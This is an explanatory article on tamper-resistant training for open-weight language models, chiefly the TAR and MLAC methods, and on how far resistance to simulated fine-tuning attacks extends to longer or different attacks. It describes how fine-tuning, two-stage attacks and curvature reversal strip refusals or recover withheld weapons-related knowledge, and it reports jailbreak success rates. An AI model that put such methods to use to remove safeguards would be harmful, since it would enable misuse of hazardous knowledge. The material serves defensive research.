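# How far meta-learned tamper resistance extends beyond the simulated attacks used in training

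## How a model is trained to resist fine-tuning, and what its training horizon is

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a language model's safeguards hard to remove after the model is released for download. The methods discussed here simulate attacks before release. The developer briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model, as an attacker might, and measures how much of the safeguard remains. The developer then changes the original model so that the same fine-tuning would remove less of the safeguard, and repeats the process hundreds of times. In the best-known experiments, the simulated attack lasts 64 training steps. Real attackers can train for as long as they like, with any settings and on any text, so the method's value depends on how far its resistance extends beyond the simulated attacks.

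### Weights, training steps, and why a safeguard can be trained away

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its neural network. A fairly small model has seven or eight billion of them. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly, by small amounts. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula called the loss converts the result into a single number, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A computer then calculates the gradient, which shows in which direction and how strongly to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. Each round of predicting tokens, calculating the loss and adjusting the weights is a training step.

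A few settings govern each step. Batch size is the number of pieces of text the model reads before its weights change. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Training is slow if the rate is too low, and the weights overshoot if it is too high. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each weight's change. The random seed determines the software's random choices, mainly the order of the training text, so two runs that differ only in their seed will end with somewhat different weights.

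Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific body of text. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to medical notes, but people also use it to remove a model's safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Anyone who downloads the model can run, copy and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can put filters around it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that such external tools are trivial to switch off on a downloaded model. That leaves only the safeguards the developer has trained into the weights, such as a habit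 of refusing dangerous requests or ignorance of a dangerous subject.

A model's safeguards, whether a habit of refusing or a lack of harmful knowledge, are stored in its weights, and fine-tuning can change any of those weights. Further training can therefore remove a safeguard that training put in, usually quickly. According to work reviewed in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a few harmful examples are enough to suppress a model's refusals. Even techniques meant to make open-weight models more resistant have failed against fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, according to research summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a defender can only hope to make removing them laborious.

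Meta-learning is training that takes a model's later training into account, usually to find starting weights from which the model picks up new tasks quickly. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first meta-learned defence, which instead looks for starting weights from which a model learns a chosen harmful task slowly while staying useful for other tasks. Its stated aim was to make the harmful task require so much data or computation that an adversary would rather start from scratch. Henderson and colleagues called this goal task blocking and their algorithm Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC). They tested the algorithm on a small BERT-type model, an older and much smaller kind of language model.

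### The TAR procedure

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to large language models with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the main meta-learned defence for models of that size. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which surveys and tests defences against malicious fine-tuning, classes TAR and MLAC as "look-ahead" defences because both penalise the state a model reaches after a simulated attack of K steps.

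The main TAR experiments start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights. Each defended model is trained to withhold knowledge of one type of weapon (biological, chemical or cyber). The defender needs a forget set of text covering that knowledge and a retain set of text covering abilities to keep.

Training begins with an ordinary safeguard that works well until someone attacks it. Tamirisa and colleagues use one called Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token in a forget-set passage and trains the model until its internal state at that token points along the vector, which turns the model's representation of the hazardous text into noise. At the same time, the model is trained normally on the retain set to limit the damage to its other abilities.

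Tamper-resistance training comes next and has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack. The defender fine-tunes the current weights, θ, for 64 steps on text an attacker might use, with AdamW and a batch size of 64, lowering the same next-token loss an attacker would. Each simulated attack comes from a pool of six train-time adversaries per subject, which differ in their text and learning rate. The result is a second set of weights, attack(θ).

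The defender now measures how well the attack went, using forget-set text that the simulated attacker did not train on. Tamirisa and colleagues used entropy for this, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Henderson and colleagues had used the attacker's own loss with the sign flipped, so that the defender gains whenever the attacker's loss is high. On a large model, Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make training diverge, and that it rewards a loss that shoots up during the first few steps of the attack and is low again soon after. Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. For Llama-3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is the natural logarithm of that number, or about 11.76, and the attacker's loss at that point is also 11.76 whatever the true next token is. Maximising entropy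 all along the simulated attack produced the plateau the defender wanted, a stretch of the attack during which the attacker's loss stays high and nearly flat.

A model that guesses blindly at everything would pass this test, so a second term, the retain loss, protects the model's general abilities. It adds the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set to the squared distance between the model's internal states on that text and the states it had just after the initial safeguard. Together the two terms give the objective:

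minimise over θ:  λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here E is the average over attacks drawn from the pool, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss (negative entropy, so lower is better for the defender), and λ_TR and λ_retain are coefficients, set to 4 and 1 for biosecurity. The tamper-resistance loss applies to the attacked weights, and the retain loss applies to the weights as released.

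The outer loop is the defender's own training, which moves θ to lower this sum. In principle that means working out how a small change in the starting weights would alter the weights 64 steps later, through every intermediate step, which is impractical for billions of weights. TAR uses a shortcut from earlier meta-learning work. It writes the attacked weights as θ plus a displacement and treats the displacement as if it did not depend on θ. The gradient at the attacked weights then applies, unchanged, to the starting weights:

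θ_new = θ − η · (λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain)

where η is the defender's learning rate and the g's are the gradients of the two losses. The defender throws the attacked copy away, starts a new simulated attack from θ_new, and goes on like this for 750 outer steps.

Simulating separate attacks of many different lengths at every outer step would take far too much compute. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat points along a single trajectory as attacks of increasing length, because a 64-step attack passes through the weights that a 4-step or 8-step attack would have reached. To reduce computation further, they calculate the loss at only some of these points, for example every fourth. Each attack contains all the shorter ones, so the attacks are not independent. With one trajectory per outer step, the defender simulates 48,000 attack steps over the whole training run, but no single attack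 is longer than 64 steps.

That limit is the training horizon, K. The attack length, H, is the number of steps a real attacker trains for. The defender fixes K before releasing the model, after which the attacker can choose any H.

### What TAR scored

Tamirisa and colleagues use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to test whether an attack has restored the knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another method for removing knowledge from models, reports that 1,273 of these concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a successful defence keeps the model's score close to 25%.

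The questions are a proxy: they cover precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge rather than how to build a weapon. Li and colleagues chose this approach partly to avoid publishing anything dangerous. They read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because it can know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a workable sequence of steps. The TAR experiments measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic and professional subjects, leaving out the subjects closest to the withheld one.

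Tamirisa and colleagues evaluated the finished model with attacks called test-time adversaries, using 26 for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. They ran each attack for 500 steps and repeated it with three random seeds. All results are percentages of correct answers.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR before attack |
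|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Biosecurity is the most informative row because the original model scored highest there, at 70.5%. TAR lowered that score to 28.1%, and the attacks raised it to 35.2% on average, recovering about a sixth of the loss. RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP paper with no tamper-resistance training, lowered the score almost as far, to 31.2%, but the same attacks raised it to 64.9%, recovering about 86% of the loss.

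An average can make a defence look stronger than it is, though. Tamirisa and colleagues found scores near chance for nearly all the attacks, so a mean of 35.2% implies that a few did far better, and an attacker needs only one that works. They also chose many of the test attacks early in the project and added others that broke intermediate versions of the defence. This is good engineering practice, but it means the result partly measures resistance to attacks they already knew about during development.

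Leaving out one stage of the training at a time shows where the resistance comes from. With Random Mapping alone, the model scores 27.3% before attack and 61.6% after, so this stage hides the knowledge but doesn't stop fine-tuning from recovering it. With tamper-resistance training alone and no initial safeguard, it scores 47.3% before attack and 35.5% after. Practically all of the resistance therefore comes from the simulated attacks, while the initial safeguard is meant to make the model safe as downloaded. In the second case, fine-tuning on biology made the model worse at biology questions. This fits with a limitation the paper lists, that where TAR keeps the WMDP score low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. Part of the resistance, then, is that an attack damages the model's general abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving those abilities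 is the attacker's problem, but they concede that it could also affect an innocent user whose data happens to contain forget-set material. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did work, as training on economics raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

Even without an attack, the defence lowers general accuracy. The biosecurity model's MMLU score fell by 12.6 points, from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the average drop over the three subjects was 10.6 points. The weighting λ_TR controls the trade-off between general accuracy and tamper resistance. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model keeps 62.5% on MMLU, but its average score after attack rises to 39.9%.

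TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at withholding knowledge. To preserve refusals, the simulated attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and the tamper-resistance loss measures whether the model still prefers refusing. Tamirisa and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished model on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions, for ten epochs, or roughly 170 steps at a batch size of 32. Afterwards, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model after the same fine-tuning attacks. Before these attacks, jailbreaks succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%). The evidence for extrapolation therefore comes from the knowledge-withholding models.

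### The assumed attacker, and three ways of going beyond the simulation

Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, can change them at will, and has a limited computing budget. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude anyone prepared to use a significant fraction of the original training compute, because such a person could train an unprotected model instead. At a batch size of 64, a 500-step attack uses 32,000 short passages, whereas a modern language model is originally trained on trillions of tokens. Even an attack a hundred times longer would take far less compute than training a new model.

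Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model, and they exclude jailbreak prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. Other attacks also involve no training. Some alter the model's internal states while it runs, and others remove connections or store the weights at lower precision. Hossain and colleagues use the word "tampering" for changes to internal states as well as to weights, and Casper and colleagues want evaluations to cover the whole range. Tamirisa and colleagues do not claim that TAR resists any of these attacks. Vulnerability to one of them is still a safety problem, but it is not evidence about whether resistance to simulated fine-tuning carries over to other fine-tuning.

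Extrapolation here means resistance to fine-tuning attacks that are longer than the simulated ones or different from them. The main result already involves extrapolation, since each of the 26 biosecurity attacks ran for nearly eight times the training horizon. An attack can go beyond the simulated ones in three ways.

An attack can run for more steps (H) than the simulated attacks used in training (K). Developers and outside testers have tended to disagree about how well defences resist these longer attacks. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but the best resistance that Casper and colleagues could find in independent tests was around several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that estimate. An attack can also keep to 64 steps but use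 different training settings, such as an optimizer or learning rate that no simulated attack used. Or it can use different data, either text on the same subject from a source the defender never used or the same text in another order. A single attack can combine all three changes. The 26 biosecurity tests all train for 500 steps. Some also use either a collection of biology text that was not used to train the defence or an optimizer that no simulated attack used, but none uses both.

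## What training against 64 steps constrains, and what it leaves free

TAR's defender learns from simulated attacks that stop after 64 steps, so the objective contains no measurement of the model's state at step 65. To see exactly what it does contain, write the simulated attack as a path. It starts at the current weights, θ₀, and each fine-tuning step leads from θₖ to θₖ₊₁. For one attack, the tamper-resistance part of the objective is

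average of L_TR(θₖ) over the scored steps, with every k ≤ 64

where the scored steps might be every fourth one. Tamirisa and colleagues use the same batch of held-out text at every scored step of a path, which makes the resulting gradient less noisy.

Suppose two candidate models have identical scores up to step 64 of an attack. The attacker's loss then stays high for thousands of steps on one model and collapses at step 65 on the other. The objective has the same value for both, so the defender's training does not favour the more durable model.

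Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define what a real guarantee would need. They call the number of steps an attack takes to succeed its hitting time, τ:

τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here L is the attacker's loss on a chosen dataset, ε is the level that counts as success, and E averages over the attack's random choices. A certificate is a lower bound on τ that holds for every attack in a stated family. Even perfect TAR training would establish only that τ exceeds 64 for the attacks in the defender's pool. In practice it establishes less, because the objective averages over those attacks, and the average can be good even when one of them succeeds.

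### Why resistance might carry over

Resistance could still last well beyond the simulation. Step 65 of an attack starts from the weights reached at step 64, so if the loss is nearly flat there, the next step will achieve little too.

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate, η, times the gradient, g, and for small steps the loss falls by about η‖g‖². If the loss falls by only a small amount D over 64 steps, the gradients must have been small, and the weights can have moved at most about √(64ηD). Since the weights are still close to where they started, the loss may well fall just as slowly over the next steps.

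How long this continues depends on the shape of the loss further on. In a made-up model with a single weight, for example, the attacker's loss starts high, slopes gently downwards across a shelf of width 0.1, then drops steeply. The attacker starts at the edge of the shelf furthest from the drop and uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, so each step covers 0.1 times the slope.

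| Slope of the shelf | Distance per step | Distance after 64 steps | Fall in loss after 64 steps | Steps to reach the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.00064 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 0.0000064 | 1,000 |

Both plateaus pass a 64-step test, though one lasts ten times as long as the other. In each case, the attacker's loss has fallen by less than a thousandth after 64 steps, a drop too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between batches of text.

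More precise measurement would reveal the two slopes but not the crossing times. The number of steps to the drop is

width ÷ (learning rate × slope)

and the simulated attack never reaches the drop, so the defender doesn't know the width. Passing the test shows only that the shelf is wider than the distance covered in 64 steps. A shelf with the gentler slope and a width of 0.0065 would also pass, and the attacker would reach the drop at step 65. These counts apply to plain gradient descent; AdamW, which rescales gradients, can cross a gentle slope much faster.

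Zloczower and colleagues draw a similar curve, nearly flat and then steeper, to show one way continued training might defeat a defence that keeps the attacker's loss high. They do not claim that every such defence works this way. There is evidence of at least the flat part in TAR's knowledge-withholding models, where Tamirisa and colleagues observed plateaus that outlasted the training horizon.

A high loss at release is not enough to produce a plateau. Rosati and colleagues show this with another one-weight model, which takes an input X of either −1 or +1 and outputs aX. The correct answer is X. When a is 0, the model outputs 0 for every input, which gives no information about the answer. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 takes a to 1 and the loss to zero.

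They then replace the single weight with a product of two, so the output is abX. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, gradient descent again succeeds in one step. Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, both gradients are zero, so the weights never change. The two models behave identically on release, but only the second resists this attack.

The same thing can happen in a real network. Rosati and colleagues removed a capability from a small BERT model, then rescaled some of its weights without changing any of its outputs. In a comparison with one random seed, the rescaling cut the number of steps an attacker needed to recover the capability from 280 to 25. A defender therefore cannot judge resistance from the released model's outputs alone, which is a good argument for simulating attacks as TAR does.

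There is less reason to expect TAR's refusal models to resist tampering beyond step 64, because the attacker's loss may not have plateaued by then. The tamper-resistance loss for these models rewards a preference for refusing, which Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge need not flatten the attacker's loss.

### Failure inside the horizon

Training against a 64-step attack doesn't ensure resistance for all 64 steps. When the defender maximised cross-entropy, the attacker's own loss, instead of entropy, the defence failed within those steps. Tamirisa and colleagues compared the two choices over 750 outer steps of training, with a cap on the cross-entropy. They tracked the attacker's loss along the simulated trajectory as each defence developed.

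With cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose only in the first few steps according to the paper's main text, and only in the first step according to an appendix. An attacker who kept going would therefore have recovered well before step 64. With entropy, the loss stayed high along the whole simulated trajectory, but only after the defender had trained for some time.

Averaging is a plausible explanation. Cross-entropy losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2 at four scored points average 11.5, the same as a loss of 11.5 at every point, but in the first case the attacker ends with a loss of 2. A defender who maximises the average can therefore do well by making the loss very high at the start of the attack and neglecting the rest.

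Entropy leaves much less room for this trade. For Llama-3 it cannot exceed 11.76, so no point can make up for another by going far above the plateau. If the average over 16 scored points is within 0.1 of the maximum, the worst point is within 1.6 of it. Capping cross-entropy also limits the trade, but only if the cap is close to the level the defender wants to maintain. Tamirisa and colleagues report the difference between the two losses but do not isolate its cause.

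### What the first-order approximation leaves out

The defender's gradient also has a weakness, because TAR uses a first-order approximation. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, which assumes that any shift in the starting weights produces the same shift in the attacked weights.

In reality each attack step alters the shift. How much depends on the Hessian, H, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For plain gradient descent with learning rate α, a small change δ₀ in the starting weights becomes, after K steps, approximately

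δ_K ≈ (I − αH_{K−1}) ··· (I − αH₁)(I − αH₀) δ₀

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it was. Rosati and colleagues use a product of this form to explain how later training can shrink or redirect the effect of an earlier example. An exact gradient for TAR would pass back through all the factors. The approximation replaces the whole product with I. (The simulated attacker uses AdamW, for which the exact factors are more complicated, but the omission is of the same kind.)

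With a single weight and constant curvature h, the product reduces to (1 − αh)⁶⁴. If αh is 0.01, about 53% of the original shift remains after the attack. If αh is 0.05, less than 4% remains, so changing the starting weight would barely affect the final weight. If αh is −0.01, the slope steepens as the attacker descends, and the shift nearly doubles.

On the shelf the slope is constant, so the curvature is zero, every factor equals 1, and the approximation is exact. It breaks down at the edge, where the slope changes abruptly. The defender most needs to know how moving the starting point would alter the attack there, because a small move could decide whether the attacker goes over the edge.

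Lengthening the simulated attack adds factors and usually moves the attacked weights further from their starting point, so the approximation is likely to get worse. A defender who raises K to cover longer attacks may therefore train on a less accurate gradient. This was not a serious obstacle in the range Tamirisa and colleagues tried, from 8 to 64 steps, where longer simulated attacks gave longer plateaus.

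Even with the approximation, Tamirisa and colleagues could not fit the intermediate calculations for all the scored steps in the memory of their eight 80-gigabyte GPUs at once, so they worked through the steps one at a time and added up the gradients.

### Short-horizon bias

Short simulations had already caused problems in meta-optimisation, which tunes the settings of a training run, such as its learning rate, by simulating some training and adjusting the settings to improve the result. Each adjustment requires another simulated run, so researchers often use runs of a few hundred steps and hope the settings will suit much longer ones. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren et al., 2018) shows that these settings can perform very poorly in longer runs.

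Their theoretical model is a noisy quadratic, in which the loss at each step is

½ Σᵢ hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ)²

The curvature in direction i is hᵢ. The minimum, cᵢ, moves randomly at each step, which simulates the noise from training on random batches. The model is simple enough that the expected loss after any number of steps can be calculated exactly.

Wu and colleagues used it to compare ways of setting the learning rate and momentum (how much of the previous movement carries over into the next step). A greedy schedule chooses both to minimise the loss one step ahead, while another chooses them to minimise the loss at step 250. On a problem with 1,000 dimensions, the greedy schedule ended with an expected loss of 63.86 and the other with 4.25. Even the best constant settings did better than the greedy schedule, with a loss of 42.19.

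The greedy schedule fails because it cuts the learning rate too soon. Noise makes the weights bounce around in directions of high curvature, and smaller steps reduce this, so the loss falls at once. But in directions of low curvature the weights are still far from the minimum, and small steps will not get them there.

This bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy choice is optimal for stochastic gradient descent without momentum in one dimension, and hence also when every direction has the same curvature and noise. Earlier work showed that it is optimal for quadratics without noise, and Wu and colleagues' noiseless experiment was consistent with that result. The evidence for a large gap when noise and uneven curvature are both present is a numerical example rather than a general theorem.

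They found the same pattern in a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They tuned learning-rate schedules for horizons between 100 and 20,000 steps, then trained the network for 20,000 steps with each. The 100-step schedule gave better results early on, but its final training loss was more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000 steps. The schedules differed less in classification error.

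Like this work, TAR trains on short runs to influence long ones because long runs take more compute. With 750 outer steps, raising K from 64 to 500 would increase the simulated attack steps from 48,000 to 375,000. Wu and colleagues expected that any method that does not correct for short-horizon bias would probably fail when used far beyond its horizon. They exempted cases where the tuned run and the real one have the same length, which for TAR would mean an attacker who stops at step 64.

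The analogy has limits, though. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate, whereas TAR tunes the starting weights and leaves the learning rate to the attacker. Their result depends on smaller steps reducing noise, a benefit with no obvious counterpart in TAR. Their theorem also doesn't show that training a defense will favor starting weights that fail later.

The point about slow directions does transfer. In a quadratic, along a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.001, gradient descent covers about 6% of the distance to the minimum in 64 steps and 63% in 1,000. An attacker recovering knowledge mainly along such directions would make little visible progress during the simulation, so the defender would have little to correct.

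Wu and colleagues tuned only two settings, so they could compute exact gradients. The bias they found therefore comes from the short horizon. TAR has both a short horizon and an approximate gradient, so a more accurate gradient would still leave the problem of the short horizon.

### How far a defender can slow an attacker

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a defender can mathematically guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow, whatever the horizon used in training. The paper, which predates the work on certificates by the same lead author, starts from standard results about how many steps an optimizer needs to reach a given loss.

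These results assume that the loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. L is at least as large as the greatest curvature, and a larger L requires smaller steps to avoid overshooting. In a convex (bowl-shaped) region, Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best worst-case speed of any method using only gradients, comes within ε of the lowest loss once the number of steps, k, satisfies

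k ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Making L a hundred times larger raises this number about tenfold. For losses that are not convex, Rosati and colleagues use a weaker result for ordinary gradient descent with the learning rate set to 1/L, and there too the number of steps grows with L and d.

Both formulas give a number of steps that suffices in the worst case. A large L therefore weakens the guarantee that an attack will be fast, but it does not prove that a particular attack will be slow. The same distinction appears in the later paper on certificates, where a defender can guarantee resistance only by limiting an attacker's progress throughout every allowed trajectory.

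Rosati and colleagues consider how a defender might use these results to slow an attack. Trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum is unpromising because such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and often possible to escape by adding noise. Moving the released weights far from the harmful solution is also difficult, because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks. They conclude that the defender's best option is to increase the curvature.

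Their own defence does this by changing the weights to greatly increase the model's largest curvature without changing its outputs. Steps small enough to be stable are then too small to have any effect. In their language-model experiments, sufficiently strong versions made fine-tuning diverge at every learning rate they tried. The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

They then prove that an informed attacker can get past it. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between its layers) don't have large first or second derivatives. Under those conditions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. An attacker who knows what the defender has done can reverse that increase while preserving the model's behaviour, with an overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model. In a test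 on a model that had 360 million weights before the defence, the reversal required enlarging the defended model roughly four to ten times.

Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. Slowing fine-tuning can help prevent someone from removing a safeguard by accident, and it may deter attackers with little skill or money, but it offers little protection against a determined attacker with ample resources.

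The theorem's implications for TAR are less clear. The main text extends the conclusion to any method that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes, but an appendix supports a narrower reading. Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of several defended models, including TAR's, and found no sign of the inflated values that their own defence relies on. They suggest that these models instead have locally flat directions for the harmful task, and say that their framework does not rule out such defences as a class. The narrower reading is sounder because the proof concerns defences that raise curvature without limit. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to TAR, but TAR has no guarantee of its own.

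Flatness slows an attacker only if something prevents larger steps. On the shelf with a slope of 0.01, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 would cut the crossing from 100 steps to 10. But if the loss also has a curvature of 100 in the direction of another weight, gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 0.02. The attacker must then take small steps in every direction and needs at least 500 to cross the shelf. TAR's resistance depends on step size too. In one pair of tests by Rosati and colleagues, doubling the learning rate cut the time to recovery from about 126 steps to 66.

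Rosati and colleagues tested whether flatness explains the resistance of existing defences by moderately increasing the curvature of seven defended models without changing their outputs. Before the change, all seven stayed below 60% on the WMDP biology questions throughout a 510-step attack. Afterwards, six of them passed 60% within 200 steps on average. The average score of the seventh, TAR, rose from about 30% to 51%, but at least one of its three runs diverged, so the experiment supports the flatness explanation less strongly for TAR than for the other six.

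## TAR's resistance between 64 and 1,000 steps

The TAR objective does not constrain the model's behaviour after step 64, so only longer attacks can show how long the resistance lasts. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their biosecurity model for 1,000 steps, more than fifteen times the training horizon. The attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. When they ran the same attack on a model safeguarded with LLMU, an unlearning method that involves no simulated attacks, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range they count as recovery.

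The attack was long but otherwise fairly ordinary. Its learning rate, for example, was one of the two that the simulated attackers had used.

### What a loss of 7 means

The probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, as a geometric average over the text, is *e* raised to the power of minus the loss. At a loss of 7, that is about 1 in 1,100. An attacker who lowers the loss from 11.76, the level of random guessing, to 7 has made the correct token more than a hundred times as likely, but the model still predicts biology text very poorly.

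Tamirisa and colleagues also tracked entropy, the quantity that TAR trains the model to keep high. It stayed near its maximum for roughly 200 steps, about three times the training horizon. Just below that maximum, though, the attacker's loss can already be far lower than 11.76. Suppose a model gives the correct token some probability and spreads the rest evenly over all the other tokens:

| Probability of the correct token | Attacker's loss | Entropy |
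|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128,256 | 11.76 | 11.76 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 11.76 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 11.70 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 10.91 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 6.57 |

By the time the correct token has a probability of 1%, the attacker's loss has more than halved, but the entropy has dropped by only 0.06, which would hardly show on a plot. The loss curve is therefore the better measure of the attacker's progress. In this attack, the loss curve was also more favourable to TAR, because it stayed flat even after the entropy had fallen from its maximum, as the model's predictions became more definite but no more accurate.

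### Loss curves and benchmark scores

Neither curve measures whether the model can answer questions. The loss averages over every token in a passage, many of which have little to do with hazardous knowledge. The standard WMDP procedure takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer. If the model gives A a probability of 0.04% and the other three letters 0.02% each, its answer is A, although its loss on that letter would be about 7.8. In principle, a model could do well on WMDP while the attacker's loss is still on the plateau. It could also reach a low loss and do badly on WMDP, if fine-tuning had taught it the style of biology papers but few of the facts. Tamirisa and colleagues note that when the loss falls into the recovery range, the WMDP score often but not always recovers too.

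An early version of their paper gives WMDP scores after attacks of this length, which agree with the loss curve. They ran 28 attacks on the biosecurity model, 26 of them for 1,000 steps and two for longer. Its average score afterwards was 31.3%, compared with 58.2% for the LLMU model and 70.5% for the undefended one. By their count, the chemistry model resisted 23 of 24 attacks and the cybersecurity model 21 of 24.

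However, a model with a low score may still have the knowledge being tested. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR-Bio-v1, the first biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues released, without fine-tuning it. It scored near chance in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and had either GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answers from its free text. The updated model, TAR-Bio-v2, showed no such jump, although Qi and colleagues found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

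### Simulating longer attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether simulating longer attacks in training extends resistance to longer attacks. They trained the biosecurity model with horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps using held-out biology text. The loss plateaued in every version, and longer training horizons tended to produce higher plateaus that lasted longer before the loss dropped.

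This is good evidence that the horizon affects resistance to much longer attacks, since all four versions faced an attack many times longer than any they had trained against. It doesn't establish how many steps of resistance each simulated step adds. Tamirisa and colleagues show one curve for each horizon, so we can't tell how far chance might move the drop. They also stopped at 64 steps, which they describe as a balance between robustness and the computation required, so the experiment can't show whether the plateau would keep growing at 128 or 500 steps.

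If all four versions had the same number of outer steps, the 64-step version trained against eight times as many simulated attack steps in total as the 8-step version, which could explain some of its advantage. Training the 8-step version for eight times as many outer steps would help separate this effect from that of longer attacks.

Henderson and colleagues had already run a much smaller comparison of this kind when they introduced MLAC. They wanted to keep BERT-tiny good at identifying a person's profession from a short professional biography while making it hard to fine-tune to identify the person's gender. They first replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their". With the original pronouns, a randomly initialised network could learn the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so a pretrained model had hardly any advantage for the defence to remove.

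They then trained the defence for 50,000 steps with simulated attacks of different lengths, including 0, 4 and 16 steps. In its basic form, the zero-step version is an older method called adversarial censoring, which tries to remove the information from the model's internal representations without simulating any fine-tuning.

The tests favoured the attacker. A search program tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, layers to leave unchanged and maximum number of training steps, up to 1,000. It could pick the best combination using the final evaluation data, which a real attacker would not have. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different seeds and data samples. Adversarial censoring made no apparent difference to the attacker's success. Against the model trained with 16-step simulations, the attacker did about as well as someone starting from a randomly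 initialised network.

Going from 16 steps to 1,000 is a factor of more than 60, but this doesn't show that MLAC extrapolates far better than TAR, because "near-random" performance means different things in the two experiments. For MLAC, it means performing about as well as a randomly initialized network after fine-tuning, which can learn the task, whereas for TAR, a score near chance means that the model is guessing.

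The MLAC attacker was also limited by data rather than steps. Henderson and colleagues studied how many examples an attacker needs, and left the amount of computation to future work. With only a few examples, several hundred extra steps mostly repeat the same biographies. And since 1,000 steps was only the upper limit of the search, the best attacks may have been much shorter. The experiment shows that simulating some fine-tuning works much better than simulating none, at least on a tiny model, but it provides little evidence of how many steps of resistance each simulated step adds.

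For TAR, the choice of attacks to simulate mattered as much as their length. Earlier versions of the defence had failed against a two-stage attack that trains on harmless text and then on biology. Tamirisa and colleagues compared a model trained against a 64-step version of this attack with one that was not. After the 1,000-step version, the first model scored 24.7% on WMDP and the second 63.9%. Adding the attack to the training pool also reduced the average score over all 28 attacks from 50.2% to 31.3%. Training against 64 steps of this attack therefore gave much more protection against 1,000 steps of it than training against 64 steps of other attacks.

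### Repeating the attacks with the text in a different order

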